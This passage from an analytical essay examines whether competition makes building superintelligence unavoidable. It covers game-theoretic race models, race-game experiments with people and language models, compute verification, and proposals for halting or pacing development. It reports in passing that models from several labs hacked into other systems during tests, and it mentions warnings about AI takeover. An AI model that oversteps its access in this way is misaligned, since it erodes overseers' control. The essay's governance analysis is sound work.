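These cases can show only that nobody has built a technology yet, not that people have abandoned it forever. Laplace's rule of succession, a formula for estimating the chance of something that has never happened, can be used to estimate roughly how likely restraint is to continue. After thirty years without a human clone, the chance of another thirty without one is 31 in 61, or about 51 percent. The chance of another 280 is only about 10 percent. These are not serious forecasts, because the rule leaves out everything we know about cloning, such as how few people want it. But they show why a long record of restraint can be good evidence for decades of delay without being good evidence that the technology will never be built.

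Delay is also much easier than permanent abandonment. The Asilomar pause needed only a letter and a meeting, because scientists knew it would end and expected to use the technology afterwards. Permanent abandonment requires each new generation of researchers, companies and governments to make the same choice, usually while the technology is getting cheaper.

The record contradicts premise 2 if it means that people promptly build whatever is possible, regardless of what anyone decides. People have left possible technologies unbuilt for decades, sometimes without a treaty and despite cheating. The record better supports a weaker version, that someone will eventually build a technology with great commercial and military value unless the capable builders agree to stop and maintain the agreement. That version leaves open whether they could agree. The missile treaty shows that two rivals can limit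 a weapon for thirty years, although neither expected the weapon to make them trillions of dollars.

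## Whether competition forces everyone to race

Even if every company and country able to build superintelligence would prefer that nobody built it for now, they might all build it anyway if each expected the others to. People often use this argument to defend premise 2, that someone will build the machine whatever others decide. We can test whether the conclusion follows by using game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose.

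### One table, two games

Two developers each decide whether to race or hold back. If both hold back, each gets a benefit worth 6. If only one races, it gets 9 and the other gets 1. If both race, each gets 4. Racing can also cause a disaster, with a chance of 20 percent if one developer races and 30 percent if both do. The table shows one developer's expected payoff, first if a disaster would reduce each developer's payoff by 10 and then if it would reduce it by 20.

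| You | Your rival | Your payoff if disaster costs 10 | Your payoff if disaster costs 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold back | Holds back | 6 | 6 |
| Race | Holds back | 7 | 5 |
| Hold back | Races | −1 | −3 |
| Race | Races | 1 | −2 |

When the harm from the disaster is set at 10, a developer does better by racing whatever its rival does. It gets 7 instead of 6 if the rival holds back, and 1 instead of −1 if the rival races. Both therefore race and get 1 each, although they would have got 6 each if both had held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it is usually what people have in mind when they say that competition forces everyone to race.

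When the harm from the disaster is 20, a developer whose rival holds back gets only 5 by racing and does better by holding back too. Mutual restraint is then a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither developer can do better by changing only its own choice. Both developers racing is also an equilibrium, because a developer whose rival races gets −2 by racing and −3 by holding back. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag together but only a hare alone. The developers are just as selfish as before, and only the harm from the disaster has changed.

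In a stag hunt, the outcome depends on how much the developers trust each other. At a cost of 20, a developer should hold back if it is more than 50 percent sure that its rival will. That threshold rises to 87.5 percent at a cost of 16 and falls to 20 percent at 25. Below 15 the game is a prisoner's dilemma, and above 30 holding back is better even if the rival races.

Each developer acts on its own estimate of the harm a disaster would do, and that estimate may be wrong. If one developer puts the harm at 10 and the other at 20, the first will race. If the second knows this, it will race too, even though it is more worried.

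### Racing to the Precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of an AI race, in which n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, regardless of the losers' precautions.

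A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if anybody's AI causes a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The maximum skill level, μ, measures how much skill matters compared with cutting corners. At μ = 0.5, a team with no skill and no precautions can beat the most skilled team if the skilled team takes every precaution. At μ = 4, dropping every precaution makes up for only a quarter of the range in skill.

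Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, even its own. All the teams then choose the same safety level, s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e, because the AI works with probability s and e measures how much the team prefers owning it to a rival owning it. The team gains εse/μ from the change, but it loses ε/n because disaster becomes more likely in the cases where it would have won anyway. The gain and loss balance at s = μ/(en), so the chance of disaster is 1 − μ/(en), or zero if μ is at least en.

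If each team knows only its own capability x, it chooses s = x/(en − e + 1), up to a maximum of 1. Weak teams take the most risk, but the most capable team still wins, so a disaster is likely only if even the best team is weak. If every team knows every capability, the leader's safety level is its lead over the second team divided by e, again up to 1. A close second therefore makes the leader cut corners. The formulas give these chances of disaster when μ is 1:

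| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

More enmity makes a disaster more likely, and so, usually, do more teams. But when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a lot, adding teams can lower the risk. At μ = 4 and e = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers it from 4.7 to 4.0 percent, because the best of five teams is less likely to be a weak one. Surprisingly, teams are safest when they don't know anyone's capability, including their own. Knowing everyone's capability can be more or less dangerous than knowing only their own. With two teams, e = 1 and μ = 4, the risk is 23 percent if teams know everyone's capability and 8 percent if they know only their own, but in the first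 row of the table, knowing only their own is riskier.

The model gives a good reason to expect rivals to skimp on safety. But it can't show that rivalry makes building unavoidable, because the teams in it can't choose not to build. They also choose only once, so no team can make its caution depend on how cautious another team is.

### The suicide region

One recent model appears to show that fear of a shared disaster cannot restrain anyone. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, a paper first circulated in December 2025, considers two countries deciding when to deploy a powerful AI worth V. The first to deploy pays an investment cost I and takes most of the prize, leaving its rival a share S. Tan expects S to be close to zero, because he thinks the winner would gain a decisive advantage, meaning a lead large enough to let it dominate all rivals. The AI works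 as intended with probability π, which rises with the time spent on safety research. If it does not, both countries suffer a disaster that costs each of them D. Their expected payoffs are:

- Leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I
- Follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

The disaster term is the same in both lines, so it drops out when a country compares leading with following. Leading is better once V exceeds I/((1 − 2S)π), however large D is. But deploying has a positive expected value only once V exceeds (I + (1 − π)D)/((1 − S)π), which rises with D. Tan calls the range between these two thresholds the "suicide region", where a country deploys although it expects to lose by it. A worse disaster makes this region larger. For example, if S = 0, π = 0.8 and I = 1, the region runs from V = 1.25 to 6.25 when D is 20, and from 1.25 to 26.25 when D is 100.

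The disaster cancels because Tan compares deploying first with letting the rival deploy. Neither formula covers the case in which both countries wait. In the same example with V = 4 and D = 20, the leader expects −1.8 and the follower −4. If both waiting is worth 0, a country that deploys while its rival waits goes from 0 to −1.8. Each country therefore does best by matching its rival, whether the rival deploys or waits. The same is true throughout the suicide region, so adding this third outcome makes the game there a stag hunt.

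Tan partly anticipates this. He discusses a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon of the RAND Corporation, in which restraint becomes stable once the harm from a disaster outweighs the advantage of moving first. He replies that their model describes the choice before a race begins, whereas in his model the race is already under way and the rival's acceleration is "the default". That may describe 2026 fairly, but because Tan assumes the rival will go ahead, his model is not evidence that the rival has to.

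### The saviour's trap

Tan also lets each country believe that its own AI would be safer than its rival's. This belief makes leading more attractive by D × (π_self − π_rival), which he calls the saviour premium. The premium grows with D, so the country that most fears a disaster has the most reason to hurry. If a country thinks its own AI has an 80 percent chance of working as intended and its rival's has a 70 percent chance, with D = 20 and I = 1 as before, the premium is 2. That is more than the investment, so the country would want to deploy first even if the AI had no economic value. If both countries believe their own AI is safer, both hurry, and at least one of them is wrong.

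This formula is very close to the "when, not if" argument, and it has the same weak point as the suicide region. If the developer's machine has a 20 percent chance of causing a disaster and the rival's has a 30 percent chance, going first reduces the danger when the rival is certain to deploy, but increases it when the chance that the rival deploys is below two thirds. A careful developer therefore needs to estimate what the rival would do if the developer held back, as well as have a low opinion of the rival's safety work.

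Tan's remedies change the payoffs. One is to make a country deposit money that it forfeits if it deploys without a safety certificate. The ideal deposit is 2D, twice one country's loss from the disaster, and Tan admits that nobody could post it. The other is to give the loser part of the prize. In the example with D = 20, the loser's share would have to reach about 44 percent to stop the race from causing premature deployment. Tan expects inspections to calm the race early, but thinks they could set off a sprint near the end, when a country that is behind sees that its rival is about to win.

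### When a moratorium is in a state's interest

Restraint can be stable in a model that lets both sides hold back. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, let two states choose between racing and a moratorium, meaning a halt to building more capable systems. Two of the paper's authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. A safe win is worth 1, a safe loss 1 − W, and a disaster −C. A state that wins by racing avoids disaster with probability s, which the paper sets at 0.85, while pausing is completely safe but slower. If its rival pauses, a state does best to pause as well when

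C ≥ W/(1 − s) × (1 − exp(−B)) × q − 1

and if its rival races, it should still pause when

C ≥ sW/(1 − s) × (exp(B) − 1) × q − 1.

Here q is the rival's chance of winning when both make the same choice, and B is the boost from racing, equal to (1 − s)/σ. Uncertainty about the technology, σ, reduces the effect of a given lead or boost.

When two evenly matched states compete for a winner-take-all prize (W = 1) and σ = 0.1, both race if C is below 1.6. Between 1.6 and 8.9 they are in a stag hunt, which the paper calls "Trust". Above 8.9 each pauses whatever the other does. If losing is less bad (W = 0.7), the two thresholds fall to 0.8 and 5.9. If σ doubles to 0.2 instead, they fall to about 0.8 and 2.2, because neither state can be confident that it would win by racing.

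A race can also go wrong when one state is far ahead. Suppose the leader has an 88 percent chance of winning if both states make the same choice. At C = 2, the leader pauses whatever the other state does, but the other state races because cutting corners gives it the best chance of winning.

A threshold of 1.6 is low for anyone who takes extinction seriously, because disaster need only be 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. But the threshold depends on states accepting that racing carries a 15 percent risk. Roussel and colleagues argue that governments are coming to see the danger as greater, citing open letters, opinion polls and the founding of safety institutes, mostly from 2023 and 2024. Those events are evidence of concern, but not of how the leaders of the United States and China would weigh a disaster against losing to each other, which is the comparison C represents.

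Making the loss from a disaster exceed the gain from a win, which the paper presents as an advance on Armstrong and colleagues, changes less than it seems to. If we rescale the payoffs so that a safe win is worth 1 and a disaster 0, we get the older model's payoffs with enmity e = W/(1 + C). Greater fear of disaster therefore has exactly the same effect as less enmity. Several equilibria are possible because states can only race or pause, with nothing in between.

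### When companies would slow down by themselves

In both of these models the players choose only once. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can watch each other and change speed at any moment. The paper was written in September 2026, after Amodei had called for pacing, which means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities without halting it. Each company chooses a speed between 0 and 1. A safety threshold, representing the state of safety research and institutions, advances at a fixed speed g below 1. Whenever the more capable company is above the threshold, both companies risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. A company's profits grow with its own capability at rate α and shrink with its rival's at a lower rate β.

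The result depends on the "effective hazard", roughly the average rate of disaster the companies would face if they raced from the safety threshold.

- Below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium, and permanent pacing from a level start is not.
- Between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, both racing and pacing are equilibria.
- Above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not.

With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. If safety research moves faster, at g = 0.9, they fall to 0.1 and 0.2, so pacing is possible at a much lower level of danger.

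If both companies race, each one's profits grow faster than if both pace, but only by (1 − g)(α − β), because the rival's progress cancels part of its own. When the hazard is greater than this extra growth, both are better off pacing. But a company whose rival will race regardless is hurt by the rival's progress whether or not it races, so it compares the hazard with (1 − g)α, which is larger. When the hazard is between these two amounts, each company paces if it expects the other to and races if it doesn't. The gain from racing can be small. In one of the paper's examples, a leader facing a rival that always races earns only 1.5 percent less by pacing until the rival catches up than by racing at once.

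These companies care only about profit. Pacing would be easier to sustain if they also cared about the harm to everyone else. But pacing fails if safety research is already far behind, because waiting for it costs too much, so the leader races forever.

Secrecy also makes pacing harder. If rivals see a company's progress only when it deploys a model, some time after building it, a company that cheats can use the delay to build a lead before anyone can react. At intermediate levels of danger, pacing survives only if the delay is short enough. With the parameters above, a discount rate of 3 and a constant hazard, raising the hazard from 0.7 to 0.9 triples the longest delay at which pacing survives. Above the upper cutoff, pacing survives any delay. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies could shorten the delay.

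The model has only two companies, and its safety research advances at the same speed no matter how much they spend on it. Nobody knows the true hazard, so we can't tell which of the three cases describes the real companies.

### What the incentive to race is made of

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tries to quantify the incentive to race. In the model, three companies each choose how much of their computing power to spend on making AI more capable, during the period between AI that automates programming and AI that surpasses the top experts in every field. Gan compares racing with a common rule that sets the same share for all three companies to maximize their joint payoff.

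The comparison uses a "hurdle", the amount by which another month of delay must reduce the cumulative hazard before a company will accept it. (When the cumulative hazard is small, it is about equal to the probability of catastrophe.) Under the common rule the hurdle is r, the monthly discount rate. For a racing company it is

Nr + κ(N − 1)π

where N is the number of companies, κ measures how much arriving early improves the chance of winning, and π is the prize's share of everything the companies have at stake. With Gan's numbers the common rule's hurdle is 0.25 percent and a racing company's is about 8.3 percent. Impatience accounts for 0.25 points of the 8.3. Another 0.5 points arise because each company counts only a third of the danger it creates, and the remaining 7.5 come from the contest for the prize.

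| | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Three companies racing | 18 months | 75% |
| Three companies, speed does not affect who wins | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 69 months | 6% |

Removing the contest closes 91 percent of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule. If Gan first makes each company count all the danger it creates, removing the contest closes the remaining 39 percent. The contest and the uncounted danger amplify each other, so the contest's share of the gap depends on which Gan removes first. The two figures average 65 percent, and that average falls to 44 percent if full-speed development carries a 25 percent risk instead of 75.

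The 75 percent is a judgment by the AI Futures Project that Gan uses as an illustration. He also chose κ so that the companies would race at the speed he had assumed. The large part of the hurdle that he attributes to the contest is therefore whatever impatience and the shared danger could not explain. Nobody has measured how badly the real companies want to win. If full-speed development carries less than about a 12 percent risk, no value of κ produces the assumed speed.

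One company's restraint helps, but much less than a common rule. If one company cuts its research to the level the rule would set, its rivals reduce theirs from 50 to 35 percent of their computing power, and the risk falls from 75 to 57 percent. By Gan's formula for arrival dates, the rivals finish after about 20 months instead of 18. More competitors would finish sooner and at greater risk. Two companies would take about 28 months with a 53 percent risk, and four would take under 15 months with an 81 percent risk. If every company published its findings immediately, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace of the common rule. In practice, companies publish later and less completely, and rivals abroad could use the findings too.

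Gan applies the model to the White House accord of September 2026, a voluntary agreement on safety audits that sets no limit on speed. He concludes that the accord will not slow the race. Even if the audits led every company to raise the share of its computing power used for safety from 5 to 25 percent, the companies would race faster, and the risk would fall only to 54 percent. With the same share for safety and a common rule on speed, the risk would be 4 percent. The model can't show how good the audits would be, so this result is a reason to add a speed limit but not to drop the audits.

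### How people play the race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) analyzed the choices of 338 people who played an online game in pairs, as rival companies. In each round both players chose Safe, which moved them one step, or Unsafe, which moved them a step and a half. Unsafe also earned 2.4 points if the rival chose Safe and 2 if the rival chose Unsafe, while Safe earned 1 and 0.6. After the fifth round and each later one, the game had a 20 percent chance of ending, so it lasted nine rounds on average. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 points, or 50 in a tie. But a winner could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback rose in proportion to the share of rounds in which that player had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent.

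The rules give players a strong incentive to choose Unsafe occasionally. In a nine-round game with the 90 percent maximum, two players who always choose Safe get 59 points each, and two who always choose Unsafe can expect about 7 each. But a player who chooses Unsafe just once, against a rival who never does, wins the whole prize with a 10 percent risk of losing it, and can expect about 99 points.

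Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would play more safely at a maximum risk of 90 percent than at 60, and that people who liked risk would choose Unsafe more often. They found no support for either prediction. They then looked for other patterns, using tests they had not planned in advance. Among players who were level and had just chosen Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe. When both players had just chosen Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about a quarter lower for a player who was a step ahead, though this result lost statistical significance when they left first-round choices out of the analysis. They warn that these associations may not be causal, so the word "drives" in their title is too strong.

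The experiment fits the idea that people take more risks when their rivals do. It does not test whether the threat of a shared disaster would restrain them, because a setback hurt only the winner, whereas an uncontrolled superintelligence would harm everyone. The players also had no way to make an agreement or call off the race.

In August 2026, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues gave the same game to seven language models (*Humans Are More Diverse*). Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56 percent of the time. GPT-5-nano did so 17 percent of the time, Claude Sonnet 5 22 percent, Claude Opus 5 33 percent and GPT-5.4-nano 54 percent, while three Gemini models ranged from 73 to 83 percent. Claude Opus 5 responded to risk much more sharply than people did, choosing Unsafe almost always when the maximum risk was low and almost never when it was high. In games with three to five players,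 the two GPT models did not become steadily less safe as the number of rivals grew.

These figures do not measure the models' attitudes to safety. Telling a model to play a bold executive instead of a cautious one raised its rate of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Pham and colleagues also tested how well a different, fairly small model, Qwen2.5-7B, understood the game. It recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but worked out the expected payoff correctly only 17 percent of the time. Some of the choices may therefore have had little to do with strategy.

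### Why the models disagree

In the formal models, rivalry can push developers to go faster, or take more risk, than they would jointly choose, and a bigger reward for coming first makes this worse. None of the models shows that competition makes building unavoidable. Armstrong and colleagues assume that every team builds, and Gan assumes that every company reaches the end of the period. In Tan's model, countries choose only between deploying first and deploying second. Even the mutual pause in the model by Roussel and colleagues ends with one state winning safely, and Fudenberg and Koh's companies keep advancing while they pace. Because these models take building for granted and cover only how fast and how carefully it happens, they can't establish premise 2, that someone will build the machine whatever others decide.

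On speed and care, the models reach opposite answers mainly because they make different assumptions about a few quantities.

| Assumption | Favors racing | Favors restraint | Could anyone measure it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a rival does if you wait | Goes ahead anyway | Waits as long as you do | Partly, from how rivals respond to real slowdowns |
| Cost of disaster compared with losing | Small | Large | Leaders' beliefs, yes; the true cost, hardly |
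| Chance that racing causes a disaster | Low | High | Only roughly, from tests and accidents |
| Time before rivals notice a speed-up | Long | Short | Yes, from the gap between internal and released models |
| Reward for arriving first | Most of the prize | A modest lead | Partly, from how long past leaders kept their customers |
| Speed gained by cutting safety work | Large | Small | Yes, from companies' own records |

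Information appears to have opposite effects in two of the models. Armstrong and colleagues find that teams are safest when they know nothing about each other, while Fudenberg and Koh find that openness helps companies hold back. In the first model, a leader with information about its rivals can learn that one is close behind, and the teams cannot respond to each other's restraint. In the second, companies can see a rival speed up and respond, which gives each company a reason not to speed up. Openness is therefore more likely to help if the companies have already agreed on a pace and can react when one of them breaks the agreement.

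The first row of the table matters most to the "when, not if" argument. Researchers could study it more directly by running the race game again with a disaster that wipes out both players' winnings, and by giving the players a way to agree to stop. If most pairs still raced, the claim that competition overrides a shared wish for restraint would be much better supported.

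## Whether development could be stopped or slowed in practice

An agreement to stop or slow development will last only if each side can check that the others are keeping it. For superhuman machine intelligence, that mostly means tracking computing power. Developers train the most capable models on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips, which are much easier to track than research ideas.

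### The physical basis for control

Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, sells the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips. TSMC in Taiwan uses them to manufacture most of the leading AI chips, which Nvidia and a few other American companies design. Three firms make nearly all the fast memory that these chips need. A few governments could therefore find out where almost every new advanced chip goes. The United States already uses this position to restrict sales to China. Anthropic calls computing power the most important ingredient for frontier models and says export controls have helped protect democracies' lead in it.

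The cost also keeps the number of builders small. Tom's Hardware reported that Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon would spend about $725 billion on capital investments in 2026, up 77 percent from the year before, much of it for AI data centers.

A rough calculation shows how much AI training a hidden site could do. During training, an Nvidia H100, a chip from 2022, performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful arithmetic operations per second. It draws about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the power for the server and cooling. The research group Epoch AI estimated that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train Grok 4 in 2025, and the newest models probably needed more.

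| Chips at the site | Electricity | Time for 10²⁴ operations | Time for 5 × 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 22 kilowatts | 5 years | 2,500 years |
| 1,000 | 1.4 megawatts | 29 days | 40 years |
| 100,000 | 140 megawatts | 7 hours | 5 months |

The largest of these sites uses about as much electricity as 100,000 American homes, and satellites can photograph its substation and cooling equipment. The site with 1,000 chips could pass for an ordinary office building, but it would need forty years to train Grok 4. Newer chips are several times faster, which shortens all these times, but a site with 1,000 of them would still need years.

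### What weakens it

As algorithms improve, training a model to a given level of performance takes less computing power. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the amount needed halves about every eight months. At that rate, a model that takes 5 × 10²⁶ operations today would take about 3 × 10²⁴ in five years, and the office building could train it in eighty days. If a ban on research stretched the halving time to two years, training it at the same site would instead take seven years. A limit on chips therefore works much better, and for much longer, when combined with a limit on research.

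Small sites may be less dangerous than this suggests. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, found that most of the measured gains appear only in large training runs. But AI now helps with the research, so the gains may come faster than they used to.

Open-weight models would also make a halt harder to enforce. Their developers publish the trained parameters, so anyone can download a model, run it and train it further. Governments could not recall those copies by treaty. A secret project could start from a strong open model, and further training usually takes far less computing power than the original run. Governments could stop better open models from being released, but they would have to act beforehand.

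A large state could also build its own supply chain. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Chinese engineers had assembled a prototype of an extreme-ultraviolet machine, and that the government had set a target of making working chips by 2028. Once China can make advanced chips in quantity, foreign suppliers will no longer know how many it has, and counting them will require China's cooperation.

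### How inspectors could check a limit

Verification would start at the chip factories, with a registry that assigns each new chip a number and records its owner and address. Inspectors would then check the chips in data centers against the registry. Satellite images, electricity records, spies and whistleblowers would help them look for undeclared sites. Chips sold before the registry existed would be the hardest to find, though they wear out and fall behind newer ones. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei supports three chip bills, including the Chip Security Act. The original 2025 version of that bill would require exported chips to report their location.

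Inspectors would also need to know what the chips were doing, without seeing military or commercial secrets. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed that each chip occasionally save a fingerprint of the model it is training. The developer would keep a record of the whole run, and inspectors would repeat parts of the training to check the record against the fingerprints. Inspectors could check a random sample of chips. If a forbidden run used 5 percent of a country's registered chips, a sample of 60 would have about a 5 percent chance of missing it (0.95 to the sixtieth power). This assumes that nobody has tampered with the chips and that the registry is complete.

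A cruder method is to limit how quickly groups of chips can exchange data. Training a large model requires constant exchange among thousands of chips, while small groups of chips can answer users' questions. But developers do a growing share of training by having a model attempt many problems separately and learn from the results. From outside, that looks a lot like answering questions, so this method probably works less well than it would have in 2023.

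People who want restraint disagree about whether these tools are ready. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Aaron Scher and colleagues at MIRI wrote that their scheme would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it immediately. But *Pacing the Frontier*, which 1,386 employees of frontier developers signed in July 2026, states that the world lacks the technical and governance tools to pace progress deliberately. The signatories asked the American government to support an international effort to develop those tools. Fortune (2026) reported that they would have to verify that a slowdown was happening and hold every company to the same rules at the same time.

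Both views may be correct, because one group wants a halt and the other wants a slowdown. Inspectors can enforce a ban on large training runs by looking for them. To enforce a slowdown, they would also have to know how fast a company's research was going and which models its engineers were using for it. In this respect a halt is easier to verify than a slowdown, although it is much harder to negotiate.

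### Proposals for a halt

The best-known demand for a halt is the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can do it safely and controllably, and until the public strongly supports it. More than 100,000 people signed, including Bengio, his fellow deep learning pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak. The statement is a sentence or two long and leaves open who would enforce the ban and which work it would cover.

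Under MIRI's draft treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition that banned any training run above 10²⁴ operations and monitored runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. The limit for further training of an existing model would be lower, at 10²³. Anyone with more computing power than sixteen H100 chips would have to keep it in a declared facility open to monitoring. The treaty would also ban research that leads toward superintelligence or makes the treaty easier to evade. People could keep using existing models.

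These limits are very strict. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train by Epoch AI's estimate, so the treaty would ban training runs one twentieth that size. Scher and colleagues set this limit low to leave a margin for better algorithms and hidden chips. The sixteen-chip limit has a similar purpose, since an undeclared site just below it would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ operations. But the low limits would also cover many universities and small companies that are nowhere near superintelligence, and the ban on research would restrict what scientists may study and publish. Governments have imposed such restrictions on nuclear weapons design, but people in a large commercial field would resist them much harder.

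Lifland names this draft as one acceptable form of the deal he wants with China. Others want a halt without endorsing a particular treaty. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, the leading alignment researcher Paul Christiano warned in November that AI systems might be able to take over within six to twelve months, and called for a pause until alignment and security are much better.

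### Amodei's plan for pacing

In September 2026 Amodei proposed slowing down in three steps, which need not come in strict order:

1. Every frontier developer gives outside evaluators, such as METR, roughly the access that its own employees have. Anthropic committed to this immediately.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
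3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, while taking seriously the difficulty of checking compliance.

The second step has a legal obstacle, because competitors that agree among themselves to delay their products risk breaking antitrust law. Amodei acknowledged that some useful kinds of coordination would need government support. Even so, Altman and Musk both responded favorably, as Karpf noted.

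In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Mowshowitz quotes Daniel Eth, who compared a pause to stepping on the brakes and pacing to not attaching a rocket engine to the car.

Amodei modeled the embedded evaluators on the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, replied that bank supervisors are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties. This was a strong objection to the September plan, and Amodei's second essay partly answers it. As quoted by Lifland, he now wants the law to require the evaluators and the government to be able to block both the release of a dangerous model and its training or use inside the company. He also wants mandatory risk assessments and outside testing, and thinks states should be free to pass stricter laws than the federal one.

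The most specific item is a waiting period. For 60 to 90 days after training a significantly more capable model, a company could not use it to improve future models. The aim is to prevent AI systems from building their own successors without anyone understanding what they are doing. Lifland likes this idea but would make the wait longer. He would also cap the computing power that companies spend on AI research, whereas Amodei prefers to block models whose safeguards are inadequate for their abilities. Inspectors can measure computing power, while nobody yet knows how to measure whether safeguards are good enough. But a cap would also slow safe research.

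### What Anthropic has done

On November 30 Anthropic partly followed this plan on its own. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, to give itself time to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from a huge body of text and other data. Amodei said no security incident caused the delay. Anthropic had also paused some model launches, and as an experiment it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on better ones.

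Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart. That fairly describes Anthropic's commercial risk, but it is a poor measure of how much later dangerous AI will arrive. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Lifland, Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates that delay using the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress.

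| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| Postponing one pretraining run by six weeks | 2 to 3 days until dangerous capabilities (median) |
| 14-day wait for every new model | About 2 weeks until AI fully automates AI research, 4 weeks until it can do nearly all white-collar work, 37 days until superintelligence |
| 60-day wait for every new model | 126 days until superintelligence |
| 60- to 90-day wait for every new model | About 2 months until AI fully automates AI research, 3.5 to 5 months until it can do nearly all white-collar work |

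The six-week delay achieves so little in the model because the company's other research continues. The waits achieve more because they apply to every generation, but researchers can keep using the previous generation, which is only slightly worse. Lifland thinks the figure of 2 to 3 days is a little too low. All the estimates come from versions of the same model, so their rough agreement is weak evidence that they are right.

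Amodei wrote in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. By Gould and Bostock's figures, each day of a 60-day wait delays superintelligence by about two days. If that ratio held for longer waits, delaying superintelligence by a year would require waiting about six months after every model, and rivals would have to wait too.

The mathematician Olle Häggström considers this approach inadequate. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he imagines driving at 90 kilometers per hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He had thought Amodei wanted to slow to 50, and now thinks the offer is closer to 85. Häggström would stop the car. The comparison works if nobody can see the edge, but Amodei thinks tests and outside evaluators let developers see some way ahead, and in that case driving slowly makes sense.

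### What governments have done

On September 29, 2026, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence together with the heads or senior executives of six companies: OpenAI, Anthropic, Nvidia, Google, xAI and Meta. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers of control: companies should monitor their models during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor, and have an independent board committee oversee it all. The companies should also keep their models from hacking into other systems, which models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had recently done during tests.

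The accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements. It sets no limit on speed or computing power, and no level of danger at which a company must stop. A company that ignores it faces no penalty, although Trump called it morally binding. No Chinese company signed. Amodei told reporters that it was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*).

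A few days earlier, Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) reports that they also established an AI Dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next exchange scheduled for November. Xi spoke of keeping AI under human control, while Trump had repeatedly dismissed the idea that it could threaten humanity (*China, US to open AI 'comm channel'*, 2026). By October 2, Trump had turned down calls to work with China on AI safety (The Star, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026). An incident channel can keep an accident from becoming a military crisis, but it does not limit what either country builds. Two governments that wanted a limit would still need some such channel.

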